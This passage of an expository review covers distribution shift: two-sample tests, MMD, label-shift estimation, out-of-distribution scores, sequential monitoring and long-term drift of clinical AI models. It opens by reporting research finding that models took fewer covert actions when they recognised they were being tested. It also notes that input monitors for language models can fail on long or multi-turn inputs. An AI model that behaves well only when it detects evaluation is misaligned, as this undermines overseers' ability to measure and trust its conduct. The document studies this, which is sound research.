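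The models' awareness of being tested makes these figures hard to interpret. The models often remarked in their written reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and did so more often after the training. Schoen and colleagues changed how much of this awareness the reasoning contained and found that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test than when they didn't. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests. If so, the rates of covert action could be higher in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

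The main comparison is also between models before and after training, with reasoning in both cases. It shows that the training changed how the models behaved in new environments, but not how much of that change came from reasoning about the rules. Measuring that would require training the same model on the same situations without the reasoning, then comparing the two versions in environments that neither could recognise as tests.

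### Learned habits or reasoning towards goals

People who disagree about how far trained behavior will carry over to new situations often also disagree about what drives a capable agent. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Gillen and mattmacdermott (2024) debated whether an agent would pursue a fixed goal in every context or have goals that depend on the situation. In a comment, Gillen tried to state the case for learned patterns, a view he opposes, and warned that he had probably not got it quite right.

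On that view, training gives an agent the ability to plan but also broad patterns, such as a style of research or a sense of what a person wouldn't do. In a new situation these patterns often override the planning, even when the agent performs worse as a result. For example, an agent that could finish its work sooner by taking someone else's computing power might not take it, even if nobody had trained it not to. The main argument for expecting this is that practical intelligence relies heavily on reusing what was stored in training, which favours familiar conduct over working everything out from scratch.

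In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of human behaviour that would fit this side. They suggest that people act by completing patterns, as a language model does, to answer the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" In their account, explicit reasoning can change the result, but people learn to reason according to their community's standards. Leibo and colleagues accept that people respond to incentives, and argue that their theory can explain this without assuming that anyone maximises a reward. That breadth makes the theory hard to test from behaviour alone, and evidence about people's norms may not apply to an AI agent trained to complete long tasks.

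Gillen objected that difficult work requires an agent to fail, step back and reconsider its strategy, and that an agent that can do this can also notice when one of its habits is in the way. For example, the restraint about computing power would have to last through six months of work on a seemingly impossible problem that the extra power would help solve. James Lucassen replied that training might stop the agent from reconsidering anything above a certain level while leaving it free to rethink its lower-level plans. Gillen agreed that this was possible but thought it would require a deep understanding of the model's internals, and that ordinary training would not reliably produce it.

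The two sides expect much the same behaviour when a habit does an agent little harm. They differ when the habit blocks an important goal and the agent has time to work that out. Short tests mostly cover the first situation. They clearly show that habits can persist in a model that reasons. In one, a model declared an infertile pair of rabbits only temporarily infertile so that it could use the Fibonacci solution. But that model had nothing to gain by questioning its habit, so the example is weak evidence about an agent that would benefit from doing so. The experiments described here leave Gillen's case largely untested.

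### Deciding when to override a quick answer

Reasoning helps with some questions and hurts with others, so a system could do better by choosing when to use it. Bogdan proposes measuring how much a model's answers vary with the wording of the question and between repeated attempts, and keeping the reasoning short when they vary a lot. This variation was not measured for the questions in the experiment, so the proposal has not been tested as a way to choose when to reason.

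Kou and colleagues stopped a model's reasoning after 128 tokens and took its answer at that point, usually before it had dropped the everyday reading. In two 8-billion-parameter models, this improved accuracy in judging whether a sentence with a word like "some" was an adequate description, without reducing accuracy on literal questions. The researchers describe the remedy as exploratory, and it is unlikely to suit long calculations.

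He and Feng (2026), in *When to Think Deeply*, built a more general system, IDPR, that looks at a quick answer before deciding whether to replace it. A fast model answers first. A controller then uses the question, the answer and signs of the fast model's confidence to predict how much a slower reasoning model would improve the result and what it would cost. It calls the slower model if

predicted improvement − λ · predicted cost ≥ τ

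where λ sets how much cost matters and τ is a threshold chosen on separate problems.

The controller sent 8.2% of 5,000 mathematics problems to the slower model, and accuracy rose from 47.90% to 48.92%. Choosing the same number of problems by the fast model's confidence alone gave an accuracy of 48.22% at best. The percentages imply that 410 problems went to the slower model, which corrected about 111 wrong answers and replaced about 60 right ones with wrong ones, for a net gain of 51. Overriding a quick answer is therefore risky even when a trained controller picks the cases.

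The slower model did suspiciously badly for a reasoning model on mathematics. When He and Feng sent it 8.2% of the problems at random, overall accuracy fell to 46.76%, which means it scored about 14 points lower than the fast model on those problems. Unfinished or badly formatted answers could explain this. With a slower model that worked properly, both the value of reasoning and the best rule for using it might look quite different.

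The fast and slow models are also separate systems, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The test problems came from the same sources as the controller's training problems. After a shift, the fast model might make high-confidence errors unlike any in the controller's training data, and the controller would then release those wrong answers.

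## Detecting a shift and estimating its damage without labels

A system that decides when to trust a quick answer can itself go wrong after a shift, so its operators need to notice when conditions change. They can check the system's answers against the correct ones, but these often arrive late or cost too much to collect. Without them, the operators have only the inputs and the model's outputs.

Evidence gathered without labels bears on three different questions: whether the distribution has changed, whether a particular input is unusual, and whether accuracy has fallen. A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others. Suppose a post office fits brighter lamps in its scanners. Every image changes, but software that reads digits by their shape may be as accurate as before. The post office then starts handling mail from Germany, where many people write a 1 with a long upstroke. This changes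 only a few pixels in some of the images, but software trained on American handwriting may read those 1s as 7s.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found examples of harmless shifts. They split COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects from all sides, so that the old data showed each object from angles between 0° and 175° and the new data showed it from the other side. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier was no less accurate on the new angles. They also detected a shift between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, although that split is supposedly random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. Their check for harm indicated that this shift didn't harm the classifier either.

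### Testing whether two samples differ

A two-sample test compares a sample of old inputs with a sample of new ones. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how different two samples are.
2. Calculate it for the old and new inputs.
3. Find out how large it gets when there is no shift, for instance by mixing the two samples together, dividing them at random many times and recalculating it each time.
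4. Raise an alarm if random divisions rarely produce a value as large as the real one.

The p-value is the share of random divisions of the pooled data that give a statistic at least as large as the observed one. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5%, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5% when nothing has changed. The test's power, its chance of detecting a real shift, depends on the size of the shift, the size of the samples and the statistic.

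For a single number, such as the brightness of an image, the statistic can be the difference between the two averages. An image has thousands of such numbers, and two distributions can differ even if all their averages match. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, proposed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) for such data. In principle, it searches a large family of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between the samples. In practice, nobody has to carry out the search, because a kernel gives the answer directly. A kernel k(a, b) measures how similar two inputs are, and a common choice is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For m old inputs x and n new inputs y, the estimate is

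MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out pairs of an input with itself. In words, it is the average similarity within the old sample plus the average similarity within the new one, minus twice the average similarity between them.

Suppose the old inputs are 1 and 2, the new ones are 4 and 5, and the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs. There are only three ways to divide these four numbers into pairs:

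| Division | Similarity within each pair | Average similarity between pairs | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4, 5 (the real one) | 0.61 and 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.13 |
| 1, 4 and 2, 5 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.34 | −0.65 |
| 1, 5 and 2, 4 | 0.00 and 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.48 |

(The estimate can be negative, although the true squared discrepancy cannot.) The real division gives the largest value, but a random division would match it a third of the time, so the p-value is 1/3. With two inputs on each side, the test cannot trigger an alarm at the 5% level, however large the shift. With four on each side, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 3%.

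The kernel determines which differences the test can find. With the example's kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Gretton and colleagues mention a simpler kernel that cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance, even if they differ greatly in other ways. The computation grows with the square of the amount of data, although they offer a faster version that uses more data to make up for its lower precision. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) still describes kernel measures as a popular approach.

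### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, point out that kernel tests return a number that is hard to interpret and require someone to choose a representation of the data. They study an alternative in which a classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones. The tester labels old inputs 0 and new inputs 1, shuffles them, trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can beat chance on average.

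With equal numbers of old and new inputs, chance accuracy is 50%, with a standard deviation of √(1/(4n)) for n held-out inputs. For 400 held-out inputs that is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 54% would be significant at the 5% level. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the test's power, which shows that if the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, the test detects the shift about 64% of the time with 400 held-out inputs and 99% of the time with 1,600. But holding out more inputs leaves fewer for training, and a poorly trained classifier may miss the shift.

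A result of 55% means the two sets are barely distinguishable, while 99% means they hardly overlap. The tester can also look at the inputs that the classifier most confidently labels as new, which is how Rabanser and colleagues found the leaning sixes.

An accuracy of 99% says nothing about harm, though. A classifier could reach it in the post office by noticing the brighter lamps.

### How many new inputs a test needs

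Rabanser and colleagues compared many versions of these tests on MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They simulated ten kinds of shift, such as adding noise, rotating and moving the images, or removing some images of one class, and varied how many of the new images were affected. Each test used a significance level of 5%.

Most versions first reduced each image to a short list of numbers. The most successful list was an ordinary image classifier's probabilities for the ten classes. The researchers tested each probability separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Because running ten tests makes a false alarm more likely, they counted a shift as detected only if at least one p-value was below 0.5%. The table shows how often selected methods detected the simulated shifts.

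| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, tested separately | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, tested separately | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on the features of an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier trained to tell old data from new did badly on small samples, as one would expect, since it has to use part of its data for training. The class probabilities worked well, and a team that already uses a classifier has them without extra work. A test based on them can miss a shift that changes the images without changing the classifier's outputs, but the experiments suggest that this is uncommon when nobody is trying to evade the test.

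The size of the shift mattered as much as the method. With 100 new images, the best method found 82% of the large shifts, 38% of the medium ones and 14% of the small ones. With 10,000, it found all the large shifts but only 54% of the small ones. The averages in the table therefore depend heavily on which shifts the researchers simulated, and they are a better guide to how the methods rank than to how often a test would detect a shift in practice. Some missed shifts may also be harmless. The faintest noise went undetected 90% of the time even with 10,000 images, but it may have been too faint to affect the classifier.

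Rabanser and colleagues estimated a shift's harm by checking the classifier's answers on the images that looked most unlike the old data. This requires correct labels for those images, but they found that labeling 1% or 0.1% of the sample could be enough to approximate the new accuracy well. The estimate may be too low if only a few inputs have changed. For example, if 10% of the images are of a new kind and the classifier fails on all of them, checking only the most unusual images would suggest an accuracy near zero, even though overall accuracy could still be close to 90%.

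### MAUVE

Text is harder to compare than images of a fixed size, because two collections may share no sentences and still cover the same subjects in the same style. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) presents a measure developed to compare machine-written text with human text, but it works for any two collections of text.

A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its content and style. A clustering algorithm then sorts the embeddings from both collections into groups. Counting each collection's texts in each group produces two histograms, P and Q. Suppose the prompts fall into three groups, homework, programming and cooking, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the old collection and 20%, 30% and 50% of the new one.

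The usual measure of the difference between two histograms is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P|Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q). It becomes infinite if some group occurs in P but never in Q, which happens often with text. Pillutla and colleagues avoid this by comparing each histogram with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. In the example, an even mixture gives an R of 35%, 30% and 35%, and KL(P|R) and KL(Q|R) are both about 0.066. The formula exp(−c · KL), where c is a constant, converts each divergence to a score between 0 and 1. With c = 5, both scores are about 0.72.

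Repeating this for every λ between 0 and 1 traces a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. It is 1 for identical histograms and near 0 for histograms that hardly overlap. The curve reflects both text in the new collection that was rare in the old one and text common in the old collection that the new one lacks.

Scores from different settings are not comparable because c appears in the formula, and a score needs a baseline, such as the random samples of prompts that Seegmiller and Preum used. Of the measures they tried, MAUVE best separated real shifts from random variation. A low score shows that the text has changed, but not that a model handles it worse.

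### Working out a new share of positives

Under label shift, the outputs of a classifier can reveal exactly how the answers have changed. Take the classifier that catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives. Pure label shift leaves both rates alone, so if π is the new share of positives,

share of cases flagged = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π

If the classifier now flags 26% of cases, π is (0.26 − 0.1)/0.8, or 20%. The 26% overstates the share of positives because 8 of the 26 flags in every 100 cases are false.

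Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of classes. A confusion matrix records how often the classifier gives each answer to cases of each true class. Multiplying this matrix by the true shares of the classes gives the shares of the classifier's answers, so multiplying the observed shares of answers by the inverse of the matrix gives the true shares. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, as long as the matrix has an inverse.

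A weaker classifier makes the estimate less precise. If 26% of 1,000 new cases are flagged, the margin of error for π is about ±3.4 percentage points, assuming the two rates are known exactly. With a classifier that catches 60% of positives and flags 40% of negatives, the slope in the equation falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the margin grows to about ±15 points. If a classifier flags half of both groups, π can't be estimated at all, because the expected share of flags is the same for every value of π.

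A team can also use the new shares to correct the classifier. If half of the training cases were positive and 20% of cases are now, positives are 0.4 times as common as in training and negatives are 1.6 times as common. Lipton and colleagues retrain the classifier with these numbers as weights. If the classifier's probabilities were calibrated on the old data, a team can instead multiply each case's odds of being positive by 0.4/1.6, or a quarter. A case with a probability of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 1 to 1, or 50%.

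The method fails if X-rays of ill or healthy patients no longer look as they did. Suppose only 10% of cases are positive, but a new scanner has raised the rate of false flags from 10% to 19%. The classifier again flags about 26% of cases, and the formula again gives 20%, twice the true share. The method also fails if a class appears that was absent from training, such as a new disease that produces similar X-rays.

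Some violations of the label-shift assumption produce an impossible estimate. Under pure label shift, this classifier must flag between 10% and 90% of a large sample. If it flags 5%, the formula gives a share of −6%, and the team knows that something else has changed. A plausible estimate, such as 20%, does not rule out such a change.

### Scores for single inputs

A two-sample test evaluates many inputs together, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to distrust the model on a particular patient. Out-of-distribution detectors score each input and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Three common kinds of score use the model's confidence, its energy or a distance.

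The simplest sign of an unfamiliar input is a low value for the highest probability that the model assigns to any class. An image classifier normally computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. If the highest probability is low, the input may be unfamiliar, or it may be familiar but ambiguous, such as a carelessly written digit halfway between a 4 and a 9.

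The conversion to probabilities discards information, because only the differences between the raw scores affect the result. With two classes, raw scores of 10 and 5 give a confidence of 99.3%, and so do scores of 2 and −3. Energy retains the overall level:

energy = −ln Σ exp(z)

The energy is about −10 in the first case and −2 in the second. Detectors that use energy treat inputs with higher values as more unusual, on the assumption that familiar inputs tend to produce larger raw scores. This assumption is often reasonable for a trained classifier, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

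Distance scores use the network's internal representation of an input, usually from one of its last layers. One version measures the distance to the nearest training examples. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures the distance to the centre of the nearest class, scaled by the spread of the class in each direction. If a class has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 5 in another, a point 4 units from the centre is 4 standard deviations away in the first direction but only 0.8 in the second. Distance scores work only if the network represents unfamiliar inputs differently from familiar ones. If the network has learned to ignore whatever makes an input new, it will place that input among the training examples.

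Researchers usually evaluate these scores by mixing a familiar test set with images from another source and calculating the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They usually also report what share of unfamiliar inputs are accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Both figures depend on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers chose, and the learnability results rule out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input.

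Neither figure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, but their rarity greatly affects how useful a detector is in practice. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. People who have to check every flag will probably soon start to ignore them.

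A per-input score and a two-sample test can each miss shifts that the other detects. When Rabanser and colleagues removed many of the zeros from a set of digits, each remaining digit was still ordinary, so a per-input score could miss the change in the mix. When they altered only 10% of the images, their best test detected the shift 25% of the time from 100 images. They suggest that outlier detection may suit such cases better.

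### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Knowing that the inputs have changed is not enough to calculate the new accuracy, even with unlimited unlabeled data. In a clinic where 20% of patients are positive, the same classifier flags 26% of them. Suppose the share it flags then rises to 50%, which either label shift or covariate shift could produce. Under label shift, half the patients are now positive and accuracy is still 90%. Under covariate shift, 69% of flagged patients and 3% of unflagged patients are positive, as before. Since half the patients are now flagged, accuracy is the average of 69% and 97%, or 83%.

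*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy in the new setting can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift determine the correct answers there. Any method for estimating accuracy without labels therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not.

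A model's average confidence can be used to estimate its accuracy if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right on, for example, 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy. But neural networks may be overconfident even on old data, and those that are calibrated on old data are seldom calibrated on new data.

Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled old cases. The method sets a threshold at the confidence level that exactly 900 of those cases exceed, say 0.7. If 820 of 1,000 unlabelled new cases have a confidence above 0.7, the estimated accuracy on the new cases is 82%.

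The model can get some cases above the threshold wrong and some below it right. Among the old cases, there might be 40 of each, so they cancel out. The method assumes that they will still cancel out after the shift. If 120 of the 820 confident answers in the new setting are wrong and only 30 of the other 180 are right, the true accuracy is 73%, and the estimate is 9 points too high.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on artificially corrupted images, rebuilt test sets such as ImageNetV2, new subgroups of familiar classes and the real shifts in WILDS. They report estimation errors between a quarter and a half as large as those of earlier methods. This is good evidence that the errors of image classifiers often cancel out as the method requires. The method offers little protection against a concept shift, because the model can remain just as confident while its accuracy falls.

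### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Another approach is to train two copies of a model with different random seeds and count how often they agree on new inputs. Under one condition, their rate of agreement equals their average accuracy.

Suppose that, for a certain kind of image, 70% of all the copies of a model one could train would answer "cat" and 30% would answer "dog". Two random copies then agree with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. If these shares are calibrated, meaning that 70% of such images really are cats and 30% are dogs, a random copy is right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, which is also 58%. The two probabilities are equal for any calibrated shares, so agreement between copies measures accuracy without labels.

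This condition is hard to meet, because the copies have to disagree as often as they are wrong. If every copy has learned the same misleading pattern, they will agree and all be wrong. The CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level whatever their random seed, so comparing two of them would not have revealed the problem. Agreement is likely to be more useful after shifts like heavy pixelation, where the random seed had a large effect and 50 otherwise equal image classifiers diverged.

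Garg and colleagues note that methods that need a network to be calibrated in the new setting typically give poor estimates, because networks seldom are. High agreement between models is therefore weak evidence of accuracy after an unfamiliar shift, but low agreement is more informative, since two models that give different answers to the same question can't both be right.

### Language models and agents

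These methods were developed for classifiers with a fixed list of answers, and Rabanser and colleagues left extending them to language for later work. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so any one wording may have a low probability even when the model gives the answer itself a high probability. Measuring agreement between two written answers also requires judging whether they mean the same thing. Another language model usually makes that judgement, and a shift may affect that model too.

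The standard tests assume that each input is an independent draw, but when an agent carries out a task in many steps, what it sees depends on what it just did. A thousand messages from ten tasks may contain little more information about a shift than ten independent inputs would, and a test that treats them as a thousand independent inputs will raise far too many alarms. Comparing whole tasks avoids this but leaves a much smaller sample.

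Learned monitors that check a language model's inputs can themselves fail when those inputs get longer, and they still have difficulty with multi-turn conversations (Kramár, Engels et al., *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

### Repeated testing over time

A team that monitors a system tests it repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes and the team runs an independent test at the 5% level every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The team could require a p-value below 0.05/30 each day, but it would then need to decide in advance how long to monitor and would detect real shifts later.

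A sequential test lets the team check after every case and continue indefinitely. Suppose a classifier normally flags 26% of cases, and the team wants to know if the rate rises to 34%. The team starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 0.34/0.26, or about 1.31, after each flagged case, and by 0.66/0.74, or about 0.89, after each unflagged case. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at the new rate divided by its probability at the old rate. The team raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

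As long as the rate is 26%, the average multiplier is 0.26 × 1.31 + 0.74 × 0.89, which is exactly 1 before rounding. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts. If the rate is 34% from the start, the logarithm of the score rises by about 0.0157 per case, so the score reaches 20 and triggers the alarm after roughly 190 cases. Raising the threshold to 100 cuts the chance of a false alarm to at most 1% but increases the delay to about 290 cases.

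The test works best for the change the team had in mind. If the rate rises only to 28%, the score tends to shrink, and the test will probably never alert the team. The score also shrinks while conditions are normal. After 1,000 ordinary cases it will typically be less than a millionth, and after a real shift it would then take more than 900 extra cases just to bring the score back to 1.

A method called CUSUM solves the second problem by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1. It can react quickly to a shift that comes after years of normal operation, but it will eventually give a false alarm, so the team has to choose how often it can tolerate one. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 cases between false alarms. With that threshold, CUSUM takes about 590 cases to detect a rise to 34%, which is nearly 12 days for a clinic with 50 patients a day.

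Comparing each month's data only with the previous month's can easily miss gradual change, because each step may be too small to notice. A fixed reference sample avoids this, but one taken in summer may trigger a false alarm every winter. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier helps avoid these seasonal alarms, if the system has been running for more than a year.

When correct answers eventually arrive, as they often do for card fraud, a team can apply the same methods to the error rate and can then also detect concept shift. But if it takes six weeks to confirm a fraud, even a perfect test of the error rate will be six weeks behind, so it makes sense to also monitor the inputs and simple signs such as a rise in missing or late records.

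## Long-term studies of clinical AI in use

Hospitals are one of the few places where researchers can follow an unchanged AI system for years and check its predictions against what happened. A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, uses the same formula in its second year as on its first day, and medical records eventually show which patients developed the condition. Meanwhile, the hospital buys new scanners, changes its forms and treats different patients, which can make the model's predictions less accurate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) adds new diseases and changing clinical practice to these causes. The paired cases in MedEinst also had known answers, but the experimenters chose which detail to change.

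### Two older cases

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on X-rays from American hospitals. One learned from images taken at Mount Sinai in New York and at the National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranked images with pneumonia above the rest, was 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

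About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so knowing an image's source helped predict the diagnosis. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, would have given an AUROC of about 0.86. When the researchers resampled the training images so that both hospitals had the same share of pneumonia, the pneumonia network did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals, which is good evidence that hospital cues caused much of the performance gap. The study compared hospitals rather than tracking one over time, but a hospital that replaced its scanners could suddenly remove such a cue.

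The second case involved the Epic Sepsis Model, which was already in wide use and came with the record-keeping software that Epic sells to hospitals. Wong, Otles and colleagues checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

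The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them. The other 843 made up 12% of the alerts, so staff had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. (*Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021) corrected this number from 15 to 8.) The model worked poorly at Michigan, but these figures can't show whether it had declined because they come from a single period.

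Epic has since revised the model. STAT News reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Epic had also made the model depend less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which happens only once someone already suspects an infection. The Michigan figures are therefore a poor guide to how later versions perform.

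### Four systems followed for up to two years

A single evaluation cannot show when a system's performance begins to decline. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months each. System A predicted which inpatients would need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Kopanitsa included only systems that nobody had retrained or adjusted during that time.

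He compared three phases: validation before deployment, the first six months of use, and everything after that. In each he measured AUROC and calibration. To measure calibration, one fits a line that relates the predicted risk to the observed risk on the logit scale:

logit(observed risk) = intercept + slope · logit(predicted risk)

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

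| System | AUROC before use | First 6 months | Later | Slope before use | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (deterioration) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D (scans) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In systems A and B, AUROC barely changed in the first six months, while the slope fell by 0.13, well outside the margin of error. A team that tracked only AUROC would have noticed little wrong. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it stays the same even if every predicted risk doubles. But a ward that acts on every predicted risk above 10% needs those risks to be accurate. In the later phase, system A's intercept was −0.36. If this intercept comes from the same fitted line as the slope of 0.71, patients with a predicted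 risk of 80% had a real risk of about 65%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% had a real risk of about 8%.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration drifted before ranking ability did. The evidence is clear for systems A and B. In system C, both changes were small at first, and system D had already lost 0.03 of AUROC in the first six months, while its calibration slope was still within the margin of error. Davis, Lasko and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), they built seven models from 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The models ranked patients about as well as before but increasingly overstated the patients' risk.

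Some of the early drop in Kopanitsa's systems may come from how they were validated rather than from drift. Developers usually validate a model on historical records, which can include test results that reached the record hours late. A live model has to predict without those results, so it can perform worse from the first day even if nothing in the hospital has changed. This can't easily explain why all four systems kept getting worse after six months.

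### Missing and late data

For each month, Kopanitsa also recorded what share of a model's inputs were missing when it made a prediction and how late the data arrived. In systems A and B, the inputs that went missing more often over time were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that staff had yet to complete. If nurses start to enter blood pressures at the end of a shift instead of at the bedside, a model that runs at noon has fewer recent readings to use, though the patients are the same. What a missing input indicates can also change. A missing blood test may once have meant that the doctor wasn't worried, and now mean only that the laboratory is slow. The same input then goes with a different risk, which is concept shift.

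In system A, a rise of one standard deviation in missing data was associated with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the calibration slope. The corresponding fall was 0.35 for late data and 0.05 for changes in patient demographics, which is indistinguishable from zero. Missing data was clearly associated with worse calibration in all four systems. In system D, changes in which inputs were available had the strongest association with calibration.

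Although the systems made millions of predictions, these associations are based on at most 96 monthly data points, from four systems each observed for up to 24 months. Missing data rose over the same months in which calibration fell, and two things that both change steadily will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis adjusts for a trend over time, which helps, but some other change in the hospital could still have caused both.

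He also argues that missing and late data give earlier warning than outcomes do. In one sense this must be true, because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately, while outcomes take one to three days to appear in system A and two to eight weeks in system C. However, the study doesn't report the interval between a rise in missing data and the decline in performance, so a hospital can't tell how much time a monitor based on missing data would gain. It also doesn't report how many false alarms such a monitor would have raised. The monitor would still take few resources to run and be worth having for a system like C.

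The study has a single author and comes from a single organisation. The systems are anonymous and access to the data is restricted, so outsiders can't check, for example, whether one software upgrade affected several systems at once. Kopanitsa excluded systems that staff had retrained or adjusted so that he could observe how models perform when left unchanged, but the rates of decline may therefore be higher than in hospitals that maintain their models. He warns against treating these rates as universal.

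### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on past patient records, not in live use. The records covered 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. The researchers trained a neural network on the records up to 2018 to predict, every 24 hours, whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They then ran it on the records from 2019 and 2020 as if it had been in use at the time.

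They monitored the model without using the outcomes, by applying a kernel two-sample test (MMD) to the model's own outputs. They also used the test to compare groups of patients and periods in which something at a hospital had changed:

- Patients under 65 differed from the rest, and more so the younger they were. Men and women did not differ detectably.
- Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but there was a harmful shift in the other direction.
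- Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage, without a detectable shift. At another hospital, shifts appeared when the number of two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, changed.
- There was no detectable shift over the pandemic as a whole, but there was one in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave and lockdown.

The blood test results fit Kopanitsa's finding, because a change in how often doctors ordered a test mattered more than a change in the test itself. After the shifts in BNP and D-dimer testing, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. After the BNP shift, it also fell by 0.26 for those with nervous system disease. The second drop is harder to interpret because the researchers compared many diagnostic groups, some of them small.

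Subasri and colleagues then updated the model when the detector found a shift. This worked better than updating on a fixed schedule, and better than leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model, which is very probably an error. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to average 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing, yet the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the diagnostic groups for which the paper prints results. Other changes in training raised overall AUROC by 0.04 to 0.05. A misplaced decimal point would explain the figure, making the real gain 0.044, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

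Even the gain of 0.044 may be somewhat overstated. The researchers tried many settings for the updates, including how much recent data to use and how strict the detector should be, and they appear to have chosen the best ones using the same 18 months of data as their reported results. They also didn't report calibration, so it is unclear whether it drifted first here too.

### How often models get worse

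In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues trained four standard types of model on past data from each of 32 datasets in healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data without updating them. Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations of model type and dataset, which is the most quoted figure on this subject.

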